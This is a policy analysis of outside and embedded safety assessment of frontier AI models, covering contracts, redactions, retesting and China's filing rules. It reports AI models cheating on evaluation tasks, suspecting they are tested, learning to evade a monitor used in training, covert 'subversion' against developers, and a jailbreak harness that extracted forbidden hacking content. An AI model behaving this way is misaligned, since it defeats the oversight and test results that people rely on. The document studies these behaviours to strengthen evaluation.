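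AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five for SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got four business days, or six calendar days, according to its disclosure as reported by NPR.

NPR doesn't say which tests SecureBio dropped, but SecureBio's earlier work suggests which kinds are hardest to fit in. A program can put hundreds of biology questions to a model overnight, but people have to hold open-ended conversations and work out why an agent failed at a long task. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, and three experts spent about 22 hours talking to the model. They noticed that harmless-sounding explanations could weaken its refusals, but they did not systematically try to break its safeguards, so SecureBio could not say whether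 a highly motivated user would get past them.

SecureBio did some of its testing of GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations. It then found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Testing after a limited release is much better than not testing, but the company can no longer use the result to decide whether to make that release.

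Assessors also need advance notice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that they often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A small non-profit can't keep its only virologist free in case a company asks for a test, so the right person may be unavailable at short notice even if the testing period is long enough.

Northgate could promise 30 days' notice and 20 business days of testing. The testing period should start when the assessor has a working version and pause during technical failures. If Northgate has to shorten the period, the assessor should decide which tests to drop, and both the report and Heron's system card should list them. Otherwise Northgate could keep the easy tests and leave too little time for the dangerous ones.

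### Computing and payment

The amount of computing allowed in a test can affect the result as much as the deadline can. In a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved models' performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this as a reason to report the token budget with every score.

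Suppose the assessor gives Heron 50 practice break-ins and repeats each ten times. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the test uses 50 billion tokens. If Northgate charges $5 per million tokens (an invented price), the test costs $250,000. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, it costs $25,000. If Northgate offers only $25,000 of free use, it has more or less chosen the weaker test, even though the contract says the assessor controls the methods. The two sides should agree on the tests before setting the allowance. Northgate should also remove the speed limits it applies to ordinary customers, since they too can prevent an assessor from collecting enough data.

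OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline. It also says that payment never depends on their findings. Northgate should go a little further and pay the whole fee before it sees a draft. If Northgate holds back the last instalment until it accepts the report, the assessor has a reason to make the report acceptable to Northgate.

### Confidentiality, publication and redactions

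AI companies rarely make their contracts with assessors public. In November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from several of its own. In one, an assessor may publish research based on its work if the use isn't commercial, the text contains no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved it in writing.

The definition of confidential information includes unreleased models, everything they produce, and any work the assessor created by using them. An assessor that discovers a danger in an unreleased model therefore can't publish its finding unless OpenAI agrees. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an assessor might need permission even to tell readers what it agreed to.

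OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect secrets and check facts. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published their work after this review. But the contract excerpt doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse publication, so an assessor that signs the contract depends on OpenAI's goodwill to publish.

A further excerpt gives assessors some protection. The duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on the version OpenAI has released to the public. An assessor could therefore repeat its test after the launch and publish the new result. This works for a finding about a weak safeguard, but not for one that needed a version without refusals, because the public never gets that version, or for one about a model that only OpenAI's staff use.

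SecureBio's principles are closer to what a reader needs, because they let the developer protect secrets but not veto a conclusion. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, likewise makes transparency the default. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. They also suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

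Northgate and its assessor could combine these ideas in a clause like this:

> The assessor may publish its report when Northgate releases Heron, or 90 days after delivering the report, whichever comes first. Northgate has ten business days to correct factual errors and mark trade secrets or hazardous details. It may not remove a result, a description of the access and time provided, or the reasons for a conclusion. If the parties disagree about a redaction, a reviewer they both named in advance decides. The published report says how many passages the parties removed, why, and whether the removals affect the conclusions.

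The 90-day limit prevents Northgate from withholding a bad report by delaying Heron's release or keeping the model for its own staff. Naming the reviewer in advance stops a company that wants to delay publication from spending weeks arguing over who should decide.

### Retesting

An assessor's finding applies to the version it tested, and Northgate will keep changing Heron. SecureBio had access to several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported mainly on one that OpenAI said was representative of the launch version. SecureBio had to take this on trust. Northgate could instead compute a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, filters and settings, and let the assessor compare it with the fingerprint of the version on sale.

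Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire automatically when they no longer hold. Northgate's contract could make a finding expire after any change that would trigger a new assessment under its charter. Northgate would then have to pay for a retest or stop quoting the result.

If the assessor finds a problem and Northgate fixes it, the assessor should test the fix and publish the results of both tests. The contract should set aside perhaps a quarter of the testing time for this, because developers usually finish their fixes just before launch. The assessor should also keep access to the tested version for some months after release, so that it or somebody else can rerun a test if the result looks wrong.

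### OpenAI's playbook

In May 2026, OpenAI published advice on how outsiders should test models. It said an evaluation report should identify which of three claims the test supports: what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist an attack, or how it compares with other models. A score that is good evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

A "harness" is the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. To compare Heron with a competitor, a tester should use the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for both. To find the limit of Heron's abilities, the tester should use the harness that suits it best. To test its safeguards, the tester needs the kind of harness a determined attacker would build. Testers at AISI used OpenAI's programming tool,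 Codex, to build a harness that repeated one successful trick across many requests, and they got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to check whether results are distorted by cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks or deliberate underperformance. These checks can change a result a great deal. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after excluding successes that came from exploiting the test. Apollo Research found little sign that GPT-5.5 deliberately underperformed, but in 52% of the relevant samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its behaviour was being tested.

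This is good advice, and Northgate's assessment lead could use most of it internally. OpenAI also commits to sharing its best methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and to providing the model's written reasoning when assessors need it to check for deception.

But the playbook hardly addresses assessors' complaints. It sets no minimum testing or notice period, and it doesn't limit the company's power to block a report. Most of its recommendations concern what evaluators should do and disclose. Daniel Kokotajlo complained to NPR about bargaining power, and better test methods don't give assessors more of it.

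The advice also conflicts with the four business days OpenAI gave SecureBio for Astra. OpenAI calls it a measurement failure if a tester could have drawn out more of a model's ability but didn't. In every assessment, it wants evaluators to use a strong harness and a realistic budget, and to check samples for cheating. SecureBio's deadline left little time for this, even if OpenAI supplied the methods. A short deadline saves the company time, and any resulting error is likely to make the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI could fix this by including the EU Code's 20 days in the next edition of its advice.

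### Why companies limit access, time and publication

Companies have reasons for these limits, and some are good, but each reason usually justifies a narrower restriction than the company asks for.

#### Secrets

An assessor that can see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design. One that works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these risks but think companies can manage them with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, and supervised reading rooms. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers. The comparison works better for access than for publication, since a potential buyer doesn't write a public report. A developer is therefore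 entitled to check a draft for secrets, but it doesn't need a veto over the findings to do so.

Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that receives them through its ordinary interface could train on them. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* (2026) describes a trial that protected both sides. The hardware verified which code was running, Google could hide only agreed parts of that code, and AVERI tested the model without showing Google the prompts. Google remained part of the chain of trust and the trial could not verify everything, so the method doesn't yet remove the need to trust the company, but it does make secrecy a weaker excuse for refusing outside testing.

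#### Dangerous information

Nobody should publish working instructions for a weapon, or a trick that still gets past Heron's filters, but the need to withhold such details is only a weak reason to withhold the result of an assessment. SecureBio, for example, reported that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol could beat a DNA screening program, but did not name the method in its public summary.

#### Release dates

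A 20-day outside assessment needn't add 20 days to the schedule. Northgate's own eight testers need about four weeks, or 20 business days, for a major assessment. If the outside assessors start on the same day with the same version, they can finish at the same time. The model may change so much during the assessment that the results no longer apply to the version on sale, but the retesting clause covers later changes. A delay can still lose a company customers, but that objection is strongest when the assessors start late, and the company usually controls when they start.

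#### Staff time

Somebody at Northgate has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits, which is a real burden for a company with three testers. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one liaison and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't renegotiate everything for each model. A small company could also buy a narrower assessment, which is better than giving an assessor a broad question and too little time to answer it.

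### Terms that should make a reader distrust a finding

A reader can look for these terms in an outside assessor's report or a system card. None of them proves that a finding is wrong, and several don't matter if the testers found something alarming. For example, having only four days to test doesn't cast doubt on a danger the testers did find.

| Term or omission | What to distrust |
|---|---|
| The document doesn't say what question the assessor had to answer | Any broad claim that outsiders "tested" the model |
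| The company chose the tests, or chose which ones to drop | A clean result, because the company may have avoided the worst risks |
| The assessor had only the version with refusals switched on | A claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Testing took less than 20 business days, and the report lists no omitted tests | A claim that the assessor found no serious problems |
| The report gives a score but no limit on tokens or attempts | A claim about the most that the model can do |
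| Payment depended on the result, or on the company accepting the report | Every favourable judgement |
| The company could refuse publication for any reason | The absence of bad news, from this assessor and from others who worked for the company |
| The report has redactions and doesn't say whether they affect the conclusions | The conclusions nearest to the missing passages |
| Nobody confirms that the tested version is the one on sale | Any claim about the product that customers use |
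| The company fixed a problem, but nobody outside tested the fix | The statement that the problem is solved |
| The company quotes the assessor, but the assessor hasn't published anything | The quotation, until the assessor confirms that it is fair |

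## Assessors who work inside the company

Even on good terms, an outside assessor gets Heron when it is nearly finished and sees only what Northgate sends. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to its systems, records and staff. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded assessors can also watch a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases it, question employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

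### What an assessor can learn from inside

Access to training may be the most valuable of these, because a finished model can behave well for a good reason or a bad one. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from outside in June. The model tried to cheat on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had run with the same software. When METR counted the cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

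METR found the cheating partly reassuring because it was crude and OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behaviour, so the company would probably notice something worse. But a later model that cheats less may only have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, because the evidence needed is in the company's internal systems.

Suppose an early version of Heron breaks its rules in 5% of tasks and the final version in 0.1%. An embedded assessor can find out how the rate fell, while an outside assessor sees only the final figure. If Northgate's engineers penalised Heron whenever a monitor raised an alert, Heron may have learned to get past that monitor. The assessor can check the final version with a second monitor that was not used in training. If that monitor finds violations in 4% of tasks, Heron has mostly learned to hide violations rather than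 avoid them.

An embedded assessor can also examine models and decisions that the public doesn't see. The Indian Express reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Heron's system card probably wouldn't mention the hold on its release, but an assessor inside Northgate could read the chief executive's reasons for lifting it and see which tests were unfinished that day.

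Employees can tell an assessor which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help outsiders find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Assessors can check a company's promises only if the promises are specific. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence, as scientists do, before anyone talks about auditing. If Northgate wants credit for keeping its promises, it should make them specific enough that a check could show it had broken them, such as "a monitor reads every internal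 run within an hour" rather than "we monitor Heron closely".

### The September pledges

The current arrangements mostly go back to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September 2026. He argued for slowing the improvement of AI because models were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Under his proposal, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and after that governments would seek a global agreement.

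Embedded evaluators come first because a company that agrees to slow down needs a way to show its rivals that it has slowed down. Amodei wanted each company to give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the company's models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to doing this even if no other company did.

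Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside check on controls but not employee-like access. OpenAI can meet this weaker commitment much more easily than the one Altman made on X.

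In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in legislation. For now, a company can end such an arrangement whenever it likes, unless its contract says otherwise.

### Five arrangements compared

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried or announced at least five versions of high-access assessment since July 2026. Not all of them meet Amodei's description.

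| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Payment | Right to publish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (pilot) | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Not announced; METR takes no fees | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | A 61-page private report on weaknesses in internal monitoring, which OpenAI says it fixed |
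| METR on research speed at Anthropic | A METR team, 12 August to 29 October | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | No fee, but free tokens | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could say that it had | A report on 5 November: progress has roughly doubled in speed |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Team size not announced; investment planned over five years | Announced as comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays Accenture | More limited than METR's as of October | Early stage as of October |
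| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six people, announced 15 October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with listed exceptions | METR takes no fees | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Risk assessments to follow |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo: six people for four months; agreements announced 16 November | Differs by assessor; selected models, data, records and staff | Not announced | Apollo: OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo will publish two reports |

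#### Time and questions

The OpenAI pilot took about six person-weeks. Apollo's will take roughly 100 if all six people work full time. Northgate's own team spends 32 on a major release, so Apollo has enough time for a serious investigation of a well-defined question.

It has four claims to examine, according to its announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. (Mowshowitz is the commentator who blogs as thezvi.) The claims concern "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developer:

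1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

These claims are much better than "our models are aligned", because an assessor can imagine finding a counterexample to each. The third is probably the easiest to disprove, since one bad transcript would be enough, but no search can prove it completely.

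METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and can choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as a check on OpenAI.

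#### Money

Anthropic says that each company in the Accenture deal expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Accenture says in its own announcement that the money is for "AI safety", which could include many other things. Neither company describes the figure as Accenture's fee or as the budget for a particular assessment.

According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says it would prefer public or pooled funding in the long run. Non-profits such as METR would use their own resources.

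#### Who controls the report

The right to publish changed considerably between July and November. In the pilot, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and had no independent right to tell readers what OpenAI had removed, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

Anthropic's earlier terms were also restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic, but readers see only the reviews that a company decides not to veto.

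On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its new terms the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

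Anthropic now has three tiers of outside assessors. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Middle-tier assessors get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has it. Its six assessors have company computers, office space and internal tools, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

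### What redaction does to a conclusion

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what readers lose when evidence is confidential. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. According to METR, the company left the main conclusions about risk alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is based on scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark. The report includes scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. That argument no longer works once the unreleased models are included. Outsiders can't rerun the tests on those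 models, but they can at least see how the scores affect the conclusion.

METR also reports no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A reader who suspects that a chip shortage will soon slow progress has to rely on her trust in METR, because she can't see how it dealt with that possibility, what it assumed about chips, or how close the judgment was.

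The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to fit it together. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements.

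Cotra's essay gives a good standard for such reports, which she calls evidence transparency. Readers may have to trust that an assessor isn't lying, but they should see enough evidence to form their own view on difficult questions and to tell a competent assessor from an overly friendly one. METR says its Anthropic report doesn't meet this standard.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

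The second reason is serious, because a report warning that AI development is speeding up dangerously shouldn't teach everyone how to speed it up. But the same passages are commercial secrets, so outsiders can't tell how many Anthropic would have removed for safety alone. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome a claim that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

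Anthropic let METR publish a less welcome finding on the same day, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply removing criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also gave readers a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such a table is easy to produce, and every redacted report should include one. Companies could go further by letting a second assessor read the full version and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They could also set an end date for redactions, since a training method that is secret in October may be common knowledge a year later, leaving little reason to keep hiding the evidence about it.

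### Objections and replies

#### Accenture's other business

Accenture and Anthropic launched a commercial partnership in 2025 to build Claude into the work of Accenture's clients, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Accenture bought Faculty, which leads the evaluation work, in March 2026. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, it would be criticising a product its parent company helps to sell.

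The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rules out such business ties, so Accenture doesn't appear to meet its conditions. Anthropic defends the deal by saying that Accenture knows how businesses use AI, that the deal isn't exclusive, and that other evaluators will work alongside Accenture. It also says that embedded evaluators don't reduce its own responsibility for safety.

These replies justify using Accenture for some of the work, such as finding failures that matter to businesses, but they don't make Accenture independent. If Accenture and METR disagreed about a risk, a reader should normally give METR's view more weight.

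The letter's conditions also raise a question about Goodfire's independence. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor can hardly ignore that its client might make another offer.

#### Leaks to rivals

An assessor that works inside a company is at greater risk of carrying know-how from that client to another. METR, for example, has people inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI.

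Anthropic responds by keeping the METR team separate. Binding agreements cover its members, and METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for the same reason, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it.

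Attackers may also target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for accessing public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

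Companies can reduce this risk without restricting what assessors see. In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, so a break-in at METR would not have exposed the data on them. The escort is harder to justify, because an engineer will probably say less to an assessor when a company representative is present.

#### Access short of the pledge

OpenAI says its assessors get "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Critics reply that Altman promised employee-like access, and that employees can do many things these assessors can't. Von Arx told the public radio reporters that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack channels.

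Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

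Apollo also can't publish a claim based only on an employee's word. Suppose the same rule applied at Northgate, and an engineer told an assessor that Heron's monitor had been off for a week. The assessor could report this only if Northgate formally confirmed it or the assessor found independent proof, such as a gap in the logs. If Northgate declined to confirm it, the assessor could say so and explain how that limited the conclusions. The rule protects a company from a confused or badly informed employee. But combined with a list of approved staff and no access to Slack, it makes awkward facts harder for an assessor to discover and prove.

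OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. He is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his main point. The lack of standards doesn't explain much of the difference in access, because Anthropic also said in September that there were none and gave METR much broader access within a month.

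Mowshowitz seems right to welcome OpenAI's agreements and to say they don't meet the pledge. OpenAI has chosen credible assessors and given them important questions, but it should call the programme a set of focused investigations until the assessors can follow a problem wherever it leads.

#### Too few people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that evaluators with an employee's access also get as many documents as an employee, so a small team will spend most of its time keeping up and will leave some of them unread. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that bank examiners work in bigger teams and have decades of established practice to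 draw on.

AI can help with the reading, but Ryan Greenblatt said the agents he used on the Hugging Face transcripts were often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details.

Krell's objection is stronger against a general claim that METR has "audited Anthropic" than against a report on one question. METR spent 11 weeks on research speed alone, and two people found real weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. A small team should say which parts of the company it examined, and the company shouldn't use the report to vouch for the rest.

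### Terms to settle before the first assessor arrives

Northgate should probably start as OpenAI did, with two people for three weeks and one question, such as whether its monitors would notice if Heron broke the rules during internal use. The contract for an ordinary outside test covers the basics. For people who will work in the building, Northgate also needs to agree on the following (the deadlines are illustrative):

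1. The assessors get the same permissions as Northgate's internal assessment team, including its chat channels, apart from a written list of exceptions. They may publish the list.
2. They choose how to investigate the agreed question. If they find a serious problem outside it, they may follow it for up to three days before asking to extend the scope.
3. Any employee may talk to them in private. Northgate tells its staff this in writing before the assessors arrive, along with the few subjects that remain off limits.
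4. When the assessors want to publish something they heard from an employee, Northgate confirms or disputes it within five working days. If it does neither, the report says so.
5. Non-public data stays on Northgate's machines. The assessors name everyone on their side who may see their work, and each side tells the other about a security breach within 24 hours.
6. On top of the ordinary redaction clause, both sides list in advance the categories of information that Northgate may redact. The report describes the missing evidence, and the assessors may say whether they think each redaction was justified. Redactions expire after a year unless Northgate gives a new reason.
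7. If the assessors discover an urgent danger, they tell the head of assessment and the board's safety committee the same day. The contract says when they may also tell the authorities.
8. The retesting clause also covers fixes to Northgate's internal systems. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary, so readers have only the company's word that they work.
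9. Both sides disclose other business, investments, job offers and takeover talks, before the work starts and whenever something changes.
10. If Northgate ends the assessment early, the assessors may say so and publish what they have found, under the same rules on redaction.

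## Assessment in China and other younger AI sectors

Chinese law requires a company to get official approval before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the public. The company must assess the service and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Neither American nor European law makes a company wait for official approval before it releases a model, and METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The Chinese assessment deals mainly with the content of the chatbot's answers, and much less with the corporate break-ins that worry Northgate.

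### How a chatbot gets approved

The rules took effect in August 2023. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, describes two routes. A company that trains, fine-tunes or hosts its own model needs a full filing. A company whose app only calls a model that is already filed needs a simpler registration. Software that only employees use generally needs neither.

Northgate would need a filing to run Heron on its own servers for customers in Shanghai, while a Shanghai bookshop would need only a registration to add a model that had already been filed to its website. Northgate could probably let its Shanghai staff use Heron without telling the regulator, but California requires it to assess internal use.

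For the assessment itself, companies turn to the national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
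| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The company then works through roughly these steps:

1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". People also read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean.
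2. It builds a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates the list every week.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks and every language the service supports, and updates them every month.
4. It puts at least 1,000 of those questions to the model. People score the answers, software scores a sample too, and at least 90% must contain none of the 31 risks.
5. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It also asks at least 300 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

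The questions in the second half of step 5 are sensibly designed. They cover China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political.

The 90% pass mark is less lenient than it looks, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the standard tests the model's output before any filter. The bigger weakness is that 90% is an average over all the risks. Suppose Northgate writes 2,000 questions, of which 50, the minimum, are about the promotion of terrorism. If Heron fails all 50 and nothing else, its pass rate is 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. With 500 questions and the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a model that refuses all but those 20 still refuses 96%. Heron would pass both tests while failing completely on one risk, so anyone who reads such a result should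 ask for the scores for each risk.

The company also writes the test questions and grades the answers itself. Officials provide the outside check. The company applies through its local internet office, and the national regulator completes the filing. Applicants normally submit their assessment, keyword list and test questions. They also provide test accounts, which let officials question the service before launch but give them only black-box access.

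In Beijing the process takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), partly because the city offers applicants one-on-one guidance. By February 2026 companies there had filed 216 models, more than anywhere else in China. The guidance presumably helps small companies, but an office that coaches applicants and advertises how many succeed has some reason to want them to pass.

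#### How many services have passed

Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
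|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), the registration figures are not counts of models or companies. The regulator's notice also does not give the number of refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test stops many bad services or nearly everyone eventually passes.

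#### Who does the work

The standard requires annotators, who label the examples that teach a model what to avoid, to complete training and pass an exam before they start. Someone else must review their work, and a reviewer must approve every safety example. The company must name a person responsible for intellectual property and employ enough monitors for the size of its service. The monitors follow national policy and analyse complaints. Staff must repeat the safety assessment after an important update.

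A company could fill these jobs from a content moderation department. It would also need some security engineers, because the standard calls for code audits and backdoor checks. But the standard gives a company no reason to hire a biologist, or to build practice networks and count how many its model can break into.

#### Whether the rules bind

The standard's code, GB/T, marks it as recommended, and its translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. Regulators do enforce the broader rules, and two of the country's largest technology companies have withdrawn features rather than run them out of compliance. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026). When rules on human-like AI companions were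 about to take effect in July 2026, Alibaba and then ByteDance took their chatbots' agent features offline, as Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports.

### The testers and the standard-setters

TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity, produced the standard. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it, along with universities, security companies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies that will have to pass the test therefore helped set its pass marks, much as assessors wrote AEF-1 for themselves.

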